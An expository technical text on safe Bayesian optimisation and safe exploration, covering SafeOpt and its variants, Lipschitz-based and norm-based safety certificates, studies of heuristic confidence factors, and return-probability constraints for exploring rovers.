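Suppose a machine has one setting between 0 and 1, the candidates are 0.05 apart, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. A lower bound of $m$ on the margin at one setting certifies every setting within $m/2$ of it. The learner knows that 0.2 is safe and runs it first. The resulting lower bound is 0.5, which certifies every setting up to 0.45.

The model's interval for the margin at 0.3 now runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and at 0.45 it runs from −0.1 to 0.9. Both settings are expanders, because a margin of 0.8 at 0.3 would certify settings up to 0.70, and a margin of 0.9 at 0.45 would certify settings up to 0.90. The learner runs 0.45 if no other expander or maximiser has a wider interval. The model's interval at 0.45 includes negative margins, but the result at 0.2 and the Lipschitz constant together rule them out.

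| Trial | Setting | Lower bound on the margin | Distance it certifies | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.70 |

The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and expansion stalls at 0.70. To certify 0.75, the learner would need a lower bound of 0.1 at 0.70, 0.2 at 0.65 or 0.3 at 0.60, and an even higher one at settings farther left. Suppose a few more trials bring the upper bounds at those three settings down to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. None of them can then certify 0.75. With no expanders left, the learner spends its remaining trials on the maximisers.

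Suppose performance lies between 0.55 and 0.65 at setting 0.45, and between 0.50 and 0.80 at setting 0.55. Every other certified setting has an upper bound on performance below 0.55. The learner runs setting 0.55 next because its interval is wider. If the trial narrows that interval to between 0.68 and 0.76, setting 0.45 can no longer be the best, and the learner recommends setting 0.55.

Now suppose that the settings between 0.70 and 0.80 are unsafe, that those from 0.80 to 1 are safe again, and that performance at 0.9 is 1.0. SafeOpt will never discover the safe settings from 0.80 up. A margin large enough to certify 0.80 from the left would also certify the unsafe settings between 0.70 and 0.80. A smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every correct value of $L$. With two or more settings to adjust, the learner can sometimes go around an unsafe region,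 but only if a safe path exists.

Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting that a safe learner could reach. If a learner knew the margin to within $\epsilon$ everywhere in a set $S$, it could extend that set to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x' : f(x) - \epsilon - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0 \text{ for some } x \in S\}.$$

Repeating this step from the initial safe set $S_0$ until the set stops changing gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The allowance $\epsilon$ is needed because a finite number of noisy readings can't determine the margin exactly. The reachable optimum is the best performance within the reachable set.

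The best setting the learner can reach depends on where it starts. In the example, an engineer who already knew that 0.9 was safe could add it to the initial safe set, and the learner would then consider both regions. It therefore helps to list every setting that has worked in the past, not just the current one.

### The safety and convergence theorem

The theorem for SafeOpt assumes that the initial settings are safe, that $L$ is a correct Lipschitz constant, and that the noise and the function's RKHS norm satisfy the conditions behind $\beta_t$. Under these assumptions, with joint probability at least $1 - \delta$, every trial is safe and, after a finite number of trials, the performance of the recommended setting is within $\epsilon$ of the reachable optimum. The recommended setting is the certified one with the highest lower bound on performance.

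The proof of safety is short. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the intervals contain the true margin at every setting and after every trial, and the rest of the proof considers only this case. The initial settings are safe by assumption. Suppose that everything in the safe set is safe up to some trial, and that the learner then adds a setting $x'$. It does so because a setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$. The true margin at $x$ is at least $\ell_t(x)$, and it can fall by at most $L\,|x - x'|$ on the way to $x'$. Hence

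$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge \ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0,$$

so $x'$ is safe too. By induction, the safe set never contains an unsafe setting, and the learner runs nothing outside it.

The proof of convergence uses the limit on information gain. While the safe set stays the same, the groups of expanders and maximisers can only shrink, because the intervals only get narrower. The learner always runs the member with the widest interval, so after enough trials every interval in both groups is narrower than $\epsilon$. At that point either the safe set grows or it already contains everything in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The list of candidates is finite, so the safe set can grow only finitely many times. In the original version, with one function, the number of trials needed is the smallest $t$ for which

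$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{8}{\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)} \cdot \frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of candidates that the learner could reach if it knew the margin exactly.

This number is far too large to plan an experiment with. For the worked example, which has 15 reachable candidates, the formula gives about a million trials if the noise variance is 0.01, the tolerance is 0.1, the confidence factor stays at 6 and the information gain stays at 10. SafeOpt's published tests ran for 100 to 300 trials. The theorem's safety guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because it holds from the first trial, however early the experiment stops.

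### Several constraints, with or without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended SafeOpt to any number of constraints, each with its own unknown margin. A setting enters the safe set only if the learner can certify it for every constraint, but the certificates may come from different trials. For example, the learner might use a run at one pair of gains to certify that the overshoot at a new pair will be acceptable, and a run at another pair to certify that the motor current will be. A setting therefore counts as an expander if trying it could help certify a new setting for at least one constraint.

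Each run now produces one reading per constraint and one for performance, and the confidence factor has to cover all of these functions at once. Among the expanders and maximisers, the learner runs the setting with the widest interval for any function. The width of an interval depends on the units, so if one function is in millimetres and another in amperes, the one with the larger numbers will dominate the choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by that function's expected spread under the model.

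They also prove safety for a version that doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, which engineers find hard to choose. In this version, a setting is safe if the Gaussian process's own lower bound for it is at least 0. The safety proof is even shorter because it needs only the first step, that the intervals contain the true margin. However, the proof that the learner eventually explores everything it could reach no longer holds.

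The two tests can disagree. In the worked example, the model's own lower bound at 0.45 was −0.1 after the first trial, so the version without $L$ would not have certified that setting yet. Elsewhere it can be more permissive, and it can even certify a setting on the far side of a narrow unsafe gap if the readings and the kernel together determine the function well enough there. The 2015 SafeOpt paper had already proposed accepting a setting that passes either test, though this gives a weaker bound on the number of trials. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to keep $L$ because they think an algorithm should use it when an engineer knows it.

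Without $L$, the learner also needs another way to identify expanders. In the method from Berkenkamp and colleagues' earlier quadrotor paper, the learner adds an imaginary reading at $x$ equal to the upper bound, refits the model, and checks whether any new setting would become safe. This can be slow because it requires a separate calculation for every candidate expander.

The 2016 paper also allows for conditions that the learner can measure but not choose, such as a battery's charge or the speed a task demands. The model treats each condition as an additional input, so trials at low speed provide evidence about higher speeds. The guarantee then also assumes that the learner has at least one certified setting for every condition that arises. If it has none, it can stop and ask an expert.

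### Spending fewer trials on the boundary

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and looking for the best setting in it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first runs only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until their intervals are narrow enough. It then runs an ordinary optimiser inside the resulting safe set.

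With two stages, the learner never has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance. In the simulated tests, the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the performance function, so a rule that compares raw uncertainties would tend to favour performance. The first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at most. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

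The stages can also use different measurements. In a medical trial, researchers might only ask the patient whether a stimulus is comfortable in the first stage, then ask which of two treatments works better in the second. But the learner ignores performance during the first stage, so it may have spent most of its trials on mediocre settings if the experiment has to end early.

The same paper tested constrained expected improvement, the kind of rule the grinding-machine team used. To make the comparison fair, the researchers divided a total failure probability of 10% among 100 trials, or 0.1% each. Under this limit, the rule was so cautious that it did not find the optimum.

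StageOpt and SafeOpt try to map the whole boundary of the reachable set, even the parts that don't affect the result. If performance in the worked example peaked at 0.3 and fell on both sides, finding exactly where the machine becomes unsafe near 0.70 would be of little use. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, an algorithm that avoids this unnecessary exploration.

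GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings the learner can certify from its lower bounds. The optimistic set contains those it might still be able to certify if the margins equalled their upper bounds less a tolerance $\epsilon$. An ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the setting is already certified, the learner runs it. Otherwise, the learner tests certified settings that could help certify the proposal, starting with those a priority rule ranks as most relevant, for example because they lie on a short path towards it. It continues until it can certify the proposal or rule it out at the chosen accuracy. If it rules the proposal out, the optimiser proposes another setting.

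In the worked example, the learner would test a proposal of 0.3 immediately after the first trial and might never approach the boundary. With a proposal of 0.8, it would work upward through settings such as 0.45 and 0.65 until the results near 0.70 showed that it could not go any farther. GoOSE would then remove 0.8 from the optimistic set.

GoOSE can also certify more settings from each reading. SafeOpt expands its safe set by one step after each trial, while GoOSE repeats the expansion until it adds no new settings. If the lower bound at each setting in a row is high enough to certify the next, GoOSE certifies the whole row at once.

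The safety guarantee holds under any priority rule, and a poor rule can only waste trials, up to a limit similar to SafeOpt's. In simulations on 40 random functions of one setting and 10 of two settings, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two settings, where more of the boundary is irrelevant. The results are good evidence that GoOSE needs fewer trials, but Turchetta and colleagues fixed the confidence factor at 3, so they did not test the version with the proven guarantee.

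Another approach replaces the width of the interval with a better measure of what a trial would reveal. A wide interval does not always mean that a trial is useful. If the margin at a setting lies somewhere between 5 and 9, its value is very uncertain, but the setting is safe in any case. To expand the safe set, the learner needs to reduce its uncertainty about whether settings are safe. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. A setting with a 50% chance of being safe has one bit of uncertainty, and one with a 99.9% chance has about 0.01 bits. Under an information-based rule, the learner prefers trials that would remove many of these bits, including bits at settings it may not run yet.

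*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) proposes a rule of this kind, which picks the most informative safe setting directly from the Gaussian process model. The rule needs neither the grid used by earlier methods nor their Lipschitz constant $L$, which the paper describes as an additional critical parameter. Because the reachable set can no longer be defined using $L$, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) bases it on what could be certified as safe using the model, from the starting point, for every sufficiently well-behaved function.

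### Crossing an unsafe gap with a backup controller

None of these selection rules can reach the better region beyond 0.80. The algorithms GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues, 2021) and GoSafeOpt (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) can reach such a region because they allow a run with a setting that hasn't been certified in advance, as long as a backup controller can take over in time.

The learner first expands its safe set in the usual way. When this stalls, it tries a setting outside the safe set and monitors the machine's state throughout the run. If the state nears the edge of the region from which the backup is known to work, the backup takes over and the learner marks the setting as failed. If the run ends without a takeover, the setting is safe from that starting state, and the learner can expand from there too. In the worked example, a run at 0.75 would end with the backup in control, but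 a run at 0.9 would succeed and give the learner a safe setting in the better region to expand from.

Relying on a backup works only if danger shows up during the run, early enough for the backup to prevent damage. Growing vibration in a slide may meet this condition, since a controller with lower gains can take over before the vibration becomes destructive. A single dose of a drug does not, because nobody can undo it. Besides learning which settings are safe, the learner has to answer a second safety question, which is what states the backup can recover from.

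GoSafe answers the second question by exploring combinations of settings and starting states, which makes the search space much larger. If a controller kept the machine safe from some state in an earlier run, GoSafeOpt can use that controller as the backup when the machine comes close to that state again. Fiedler and colleagues describe this variant as tailored to high-dimensional dynamical problems.

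### Why a grid limits the number of settings

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of candidates, so an engineer tuning continuous gains has to place a grid over them. The simulated tests of StageOpt and GoOSE with two settings used 25 values per setting, or 625 candidates. With four settings, the same spacing gives 390,625. After every trial, the learner has to update the bounds for all of them and, to find the expanders, compare safe candidates with those outside the safe set. If half the candidates are safe, that means up to about 98,000 comparisons with two settings and 38 billion with four.

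A coarser grid reduces the work but can stop expansion altogether. To certify a neighbour at distance $s$, the learner needs a lower bound of at least $L\,s$. In the worked example, with $L = 2$ and candidates 0.05 apart, a lower bound of 0.1 was just enough to get from 0.65 to 0.70. With candidates 0.1 apart, every step would require a lower bound of at least 0.2, and the learner would stall earlier. A finer grid makes each step easier to certify, but it adds reachable candidates and therefore increases the number of trials in the convergence theorem.

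Researchers have tried several alternatives to a single grid over the whole space. Fiedler and colleagues mention two variants. One searches with a swarm of moving points, but its safety guarantee is only heuristic. The other uses random projections to reduce the number of dimensions, and researchers have used it to tune a particle accelerator. Tokmak and colleagues divide the space into smaller regions and put a separate grid on each. The function's norm may also be smaller within a region than over the whole space, which would let the learner use tighter bounds and explore faster.

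Removing the grid solves only the computing problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues also name a statistical problem: engineers find it hard to define a suitable Gaussian process model when there are many settings.

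## When the smoothness assumptions behind the guarantee are wrong

SafeOpt uses lower bounds to certify settings as safe, so it is safe only if the confidence factor in those bounds is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid confidence factor. Programmers chose a constant instead: 2 in Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in an early version of GoSafeOpt.

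### How often a constant factor fails

To test how this affects safety, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with an RKHS norm of 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and calculated a correct Lipschitz constant from the function. SafeOpt then ran 20 trials from a random safe starting point. They repeated this 10,000 times per function with fresh noise.

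On one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial when the factor was fixed at 2. None did when the factor came from the valid formula, with the true norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%. Entering a norm of 2.5 instead of 10 led to unsafe trials in 1,338 runs, although a correct bound would have allowed about 100.

| Confidence factor | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
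|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance is how far the recommended setting had climbed from the safety threshold towards the best value anywhere.

The function with 2,862 failures was the worst of the 100. With the norm understated as 2.5, the average failure rate was only 0.86%, below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is for each function separately, and an engineer with one machine gets no benefit from low failure rates on others. Someone who tested the software on a hundred simulated machines and looked only at the total would therefore miss the violation.

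The failures occur because a valid error bar multiplies the model's standard deviation by the norm bound plus a term for noise. For a function with a norm of 10, that factor is at least 10, and for some functions the regression's error is as large as the norm times the standard deviation. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, a valid error bar extends at least 1 unit either side of the prediction, while a factor of 2 gives only 0.2. Entering a norm of 2.5 did less harm than using a constant factor of 2 because the formula still adds the noise term.

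Most functions stay well away from this worst case, which is why the average failure rate was only 4%. But failure rates vary widely between functions. In the earlier test of two-standard-deviation error bars, the failure rate averaged 27% with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the bars held almost every time for some functions and failed almost every time for others. An engineer can't tell in advance which kind of function a machine has.

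### Why a generous norm bound does not help

Assuming a large norm guards against unsafe experiments but can prevent the learner from exploring. With the norm bound set to 20, twice the true value, no run was unsafe, but 68% could not begin exploring because the lower bounds were too low to certify any new experiment as safe. Even with the exact norm, 30% of runs could not begin.

The two-reading example for the slide shows how a learner gets stuck. The readings were 1.5 at gain 20 and 1.2 at gain 24, and with $B = 2$ the model could certify gains up to just over 26. With $B = 9$, the confidence factor rises from 6.08 to 13.08. The lower bound at gain 24 becomes 1.21 − 13.08 × 0.097 = −0.06, so the model can no longer certify gain 24, even though the learner has already run it with plenty of margin.

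It is also hard to tell whether a bound is generous. Multiplying a function by ten multiplies its norm by ten, so the norm depends on the units of measurement. For many kernels, the norm weights rapid variation heavily, so a jagged function has a large norm, but this does not give an engineer a way to calculate a bound from what they know about a machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that nobody can ensure SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a norm bound.

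The true norm may be very large because of behaviour in regions that the learner should never enter. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a fixed number at every step. If the number is 0.9999, a disturbance shrinks to less than 1% of its size in 50,000 steps. If it is 1.0001, the disturbance grows 148-fold. A score based on that distance therefore drops sharply at the edge of stability, and a single norm for the whole range has to be large enough to account for that drop.

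### Wrong kernel settings, and why tuning first is no way out

A norm bound refers to one kernel, so a wrong length-scale can invalidate it. If an engineer sets the length-scale too long, the model correlates distant settings too strongly and its standard deviations shrink. A norm bound that was correct for the right length-scale may then be too low.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a length-scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 9.43% of runs (943 of 10,000) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function can't have a lower failure rate than the average, but both are far above 1%. A length-scale five times too short made the search less effective. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length-scale barely affected performance.

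Ordinary Bayesian optimisation refits the length-scale as data arrive. Theory on whether error bounds still hold after this refitting is only slowly emerging. Refitting poses a further problem in safe exploration because all the data come from the safe region, where the function may be much smoother than it is just outside.

The confidence factor can't safely be set by trial and error, as engineers usually set awkward parameters, because it is supposed to make every trial safe. An engineer who raises it until the failures stop has already had the failures. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from trials on the machine has the same problem. Fiedler and colleagues therefore decline to compare SafeOpt with a tuned constant against SafeOpt with a valid factor, since a learner that needs a tuning phase solves a different and easier problem.

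### Leaving the norm out of the safety decision

They propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which certifies settings with the Lipschitz bound introduced earlier, $y - E - L\,d$. Its safety therefore depends only on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise limit $E$. Otherwise LoSBO works like SafeOpt and still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to run.

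The safety proof is the same as SafeOpt's, with $y - E$ in place of the model's lower bound. If the learner ran $x$, read $y$ and then certified $x'$, then

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the kernel or the confidence factor, so an engineer can set both freely, and even change them during a run. A bad choice only wastes trials. In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO used a factor of 2, which made it explore aggressively, and it had no unsafe runs. Only 0.02% of its runs never got started, and its final performance was 91%, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with a valid factor.

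In exchange, there is no proof that LoSBO eventually explores everything within reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck on some functions, though they never saw this happen. They also note that at a safe setting close to the threshold, noise can push the reading below zero, which may lead an operator to stop the machine. Making $E$ twice the true noise limit prevents these false alarms, because every newly certified setting then has a margin at least as large as the noise.

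Each reading LoSBO takes certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, so an ordinary optimiser can search inside each ball without a grid. With one setting to tune, a variant that works this way did almost as well as LoSBO. The team also ran the variant on test functions with two, six and ten settings, where a fine grid would be impractical.

### How a wrong Lipschitz constant defeats LoSBO

For these tests, Fiedler and colleagues measured the steepest slope of each function on a fine grid and added 10%. An engineer can't do that with a real machine and has to assume a value for $L$. Suppose the margin at setting 0.2 is 0.6, readings are exact and the engineer assumes $L = 2$. LoSBO then certifies every setting up to 0.5, because at that slope the margin takes a distance of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 to reach zero. If the true constant is 4, the margin can reach zero at 0.35 and fall to −0.6 at 0.5,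 so half of the newly certified range may be unsafe.

Measurements can sometimes show that $L$ is too small. If a trial at 0.3 showed a margin of 0.2, the margin would have fallen by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1, which is impossible with $L = 2$. But the learner favours uncertain settings, which often lie at the far edge of the safe set, so it may run 0.5 before 0.3. LoSBO as published also never removes a setting from its safe set, so it would still treat 0.5 as safe after the trial at 0.3, unless someone added a check that stops the experiment when two readings differ by more than $L$ allows.

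Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise limit are also usually unknown, and that estimating $L$ is itself delicate. Fiedler and colleagues accept that practitioners have to judge these assumptions case by case, and suggest getting $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulation.

The objection is fair, but the Lipschitz constant still looks like the better number to depend on. It has a physical meaning, such as millimetres of extra vibration per unit of gain, so people who know the machine can debate its value. It also has to be right only on the safe side of the threshold. A continuous margin must pass through zero before it becomes negative, so a steeper fall beyond that point doesn't invalidate any certificate. If the engineer sets the threshold well before the edge of stability, $L$ need not account for the steep drop there,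 whereas the RKHS norm over the whole range must. If the margin jumps from safe to unsafe, it has no Lipschitz constant, and LoSBO offers no protection.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to estimate it. Readings alone give only a lower limit on it. The smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of exact readings is easy to compute, but the true function's norm may be any amount larger.

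To get an upper limit on the true function's norm, Tokmak and colleagues simulated thousands of functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernels with partly random weights and centres, so its norm is known exactly. They average these norms and add an allowance for the finite number of simulations. In one example with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The proof assumes that the simulated functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. They admit this can be false, particularly when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the range of random weights is too narrow.

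In 2025 Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a ranking of the simulated norms. They assume that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms, so it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. With 1,000 simulated functions and a permitted 10% chance of underestimating the norm, the learner can discard about the 78 largest norms and use the next largest as $B$. The true norm exceeds that value about 8% of the time, and the remaining 2 percentage points allow for random sampling error in the simulation.

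The chance of underestimating the norm weakens the safety guarantee. If the learner has up to a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and the error bounds have up to a 1% chance of failing, the learner stays safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. SafeOpt with a known norm would guarantee 99%.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice. However, the test favoured the method, because these functions were also weighted sums of kernels at random centres, much like the simulated ones. In another test, on a function with a norm of 5, the new method found the optimum safely. SafeOpt was too cautious to find it in the available trials when it assumed a norm of 25, and made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1. The new method also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm balances upright,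 in 30 trials without a failure.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their guarantee. A real machine has one fixed response, and the simulated functions only stand in for the distribution that response was drawn from, which nobody can sample. They describe the result as essentially Bayesian. It is therefore a guarantee for an average over hypothetical machines, which SafeOpt's theorem was meant to avoid.

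### Simulating the noise or the whole function

Two later papers from the same group build their bounds with the scenario approach, an established tool in control engineering. It bounds an unknown random quantity by drawing many samples and using the most extreme one as the limit. The theory gives the number of samples needed for a new draw to stay within that limit with a chosen probability.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, apply this to measurement noise. The standard confidence factor requires noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Their version works with any noise that a computer can sample, including heavy-tailed noise. For a single function, with a 10% chance that a reading's noise exceeds its limit and 99.9% confidence in the sampling, the first trial takes 71 draws and the hundredth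 takes 158. The draws are easy to get because they need no experiments.

In one simulated test, the noise was heavy-tailed, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 times the setting. The standard learner made unsafe trials and the proposed learner did not. But the standard learner had been given a noise level of 0.00001, so the test is better evidence about the effect of entering the wrong noise level than about the effect of heavy tails. The larger problem also remains, because the proposed method still assumes that the RKHS norm is known.

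Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, sample candidates for the unknown function. The engineer chooses a set of building-block functions and a distribution for their weights. The computer draws random functions, adjusts each one to fit the readings, and takes the highest and lowest values at every setting as the bounds. The method needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant, and if the building blocks have jumps, the bounds can also cover functions with jumps.

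The original theory requires 21,338 sampled functions in an example with 1,000 candidate settings. Only 41 of them touched the upper or lower bound anywhere. With a refined version of the theory that takes this into account, 674 functions were enough, after 1,877 draws in total.

The guarantee is that each individual trial is safe with probability at least 90%. If failures were independent, a learner with exactly that probability would complete 20 trials without a failure about 12% of the time. Tokmak and colleagues ran 20 trials on a real Furuta pendulum with no violation, so the bounds were probably much more cautious than the guarantee required. Like the 2025 norm estimate, the guarantee assumes that the real function is drawn from the simulated distribution, and they leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

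### Extrapolating the norm from denser and denser readings

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, assume extra smoothness instead of using the random draw. They fit the smoothest function through a set of exact readings, compute its norm, and repeat with denser readings. The norm rises towards the true value. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of the spacing between readings, and they can estimate that power from the trend.

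Suppose the squared norm is 2.8 at a spacing of 0.4, 3.4 at 0.2 and 3.7 at 0.1. The gains are 0.6 and 0.3. If they keep halving, the squared norm approaches 4, so the true norm is 2. A second version of the method estimates an upper bound on the norm by summing upper limits on all future gains. If the function doesn't belong to the kernel's function space, the computed norms keep growing without limit, which is easy to notice.

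The method needs enough noise-free readings for the trend to have settled, and all of them must be safe to take. These conditions are realistic when the function is a computer program. For example, some controllers solve a demanding optimisation problem at every step, and engineers who want to replace one with a fast approximation can run the slow original on a computer as often as they like. A learner that tunes a physical slide has noisy readings from a small safe region, so for now it can't use the method. Wenzel and colleagues also restrict the method to kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, which excludes the popular squared exponential kernel.

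### The case for heuristic factors

Teams that used constant factors report successful experiments on real robots. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, 96% of runs with a factor of 2 had no unsafe trial, only 2% never got started, and the final settings were better than with the valid factor. A valid bound has to hold for the worst function of a given norm, and the functions that describe most machines are probably far from the worst.

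Fiedler and colleagues accept this record and conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, used this way, produce "cautious" behaviour rather than enforce hard safety constraints. Caution is enough when an unsafe trial only spoils an experiment, as when a robot falls over and someone sets it upright. Even SafeOpt with a constant factor may then be too conservative, and an algorithm that allows some crashes and learns from them can find better settings. If one failure would wreck the machine or injure a patient, a method that fails in 4% of runs on average, and in 29% on an unlucky function, is unacceptable.

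Tokmak and colleagues add that fixing the factor makes the theorems about safety and optimality meaningless in practice. A paper that proves safety for one factor but runs its robot with another has shown that a theorem holds and, separately, that the robot came through one set of trials undamaged. An engineer who can justify a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit can still explore boldly with a small factor, because in LoSBO that factor affects which certified setting is tried next but not which settings count as safe.

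## Avoiding states from which there is no safe way back

SafeOpt and LoSBO treat each trial as a separate run that starts from the same conditions. But when a rover explores unfamiliar ground, each drive begins where the last one ended. The rover may roll down a slope onto firm, level ground without breaking any limit, then be unable to climb back out, which ends the mission unless someone can fetch it. Better error bounds on the ground would not help, because the ground itself is safe. Before driving down, the rover has to check whether it can get back.

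The methods below divide the world into a finite number of states, such as squares on a map, with a few actions in each, such as driving to a neighbouring square. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. This model is a Markov decision process, whose constrained version was described earlier.

### Why exploration theory assumes that mistakes are reversible

An environment is ergodic if a learner can get from any state to any other by following some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe such an environment as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven.

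Standard exploration algorithms assume that the learner can always reach the states it has not yet explored. R-max and similar algorithms add a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions, which leads the learner toward the parts of the system it has explored least. Each visit provides new information, so with finitely many states the learner eventually runs out of unfamiliar ones. An irreversible move can put unexplored states out of reach, and this guarantee then no longer applies.

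Most physical systems are not ergodic, meaning that some states can't be reached from others. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel model a Mars rover that stays upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only 5 degrees without slipping, so it can drive down many slopes that it can't drive back up. Instructions from Earth arrive with a delay of 16.6 minutes, in which the rover could travel about 20 metres, so an operator can't always intervene in time.

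Ignoring the problem also makes exploration worse. In Moldovan and Abbeel's randomly generated grid worlds, learners with a safety constraint explored more of the map than learners without one, which tended to get stuck early.

### Requiring a good chance of return

Suppose mission control may recall the rover at any moment. Moldovan and Abbeel call an outward policy safe if there is a return policy that would bring the rover home from wherever the recall finds it, with at least a required probability. If $s_0$ is home, $S_T$ is the state at the recall time $T$, and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability, the condition is

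$$\Pr(\text{the return policy reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This probability accounts for uncertainty about the terrain, any randomness in the rover's moves, and the timing of the recall. In the Mars simulations, the chance of a recall was 0.1% at each step.

If a learner could take only actions from which it was certain to return safely, it could do almost nothing. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) considers a solar-powered rover whose faults occur at random at a known average rate. The number of faults on a drive then has no upper limit, so whatever safety threshold is set, there is always a small chance that a series of faults will break it.

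The condition also requires a single return policy for all the terrains the rover considers possible. Suppose the rover knows that exactly one of two routes leads out of a crater, and that the other ends in soft sand. A way out exists, but a rover that can't tell the routes apart has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

The rover also cannot plan with an average of the possible terrains. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rover can always climb a particular slope and a 20% chance that it never can. On the averaged map, each attempt succeeds with probability 80%, so five attempts almost guarantee success. In reality, the chance of ever climbing the slope stays at 80% however often the rover tries. Moldovan and Abbeel make a related criticism of the 2008 turbine method, which uses a best estimate of the dynamics to assess safety and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

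Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time on large maps. The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a map. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true", and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. On the map, the way home passes through one state for each clause, and the rover can leave a state only if at least one of that clause's options holds. The rover has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so it can be hard to tell whether even one simple trip has any chance of return.

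### A cautious approximation

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact probability with a lower bound that a computer can calculate quickly. The rover plans on the averaged map after all, but pays a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. If $P(s')$ is the true but unknown probability that the move leads to state $s'$, and $\bar p(s')$ is its average over the possible terrains, the penalty is

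$$\sum_{s'} E\left[\max\left(0,\ \bar p(s') - P(s')\right)\right].$$

For the slope that is climbable with probability 80%, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. Let $v$ be the resulting bound on the chance of return. On the averaged map, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the rover where it was, so $v = 0.8 - 0.32 + 0.2v$, which gives $v = 0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the bound is safe, but it implies a 0.4 risk of failure, twice the true risk. Without the penalty, the same equation gives $v = 1$, which wrongly implies that the rover is certain to return.

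The rover first calculates the best return policy and its bound for every state. It then looks for the outward policy that collects the most exploration bonus while keeping the overall bound at or above the required level. Linear programming can solve both problems, the second of which is a constrained Markov decision process. The rover then takes one step, updates its map and plans again.

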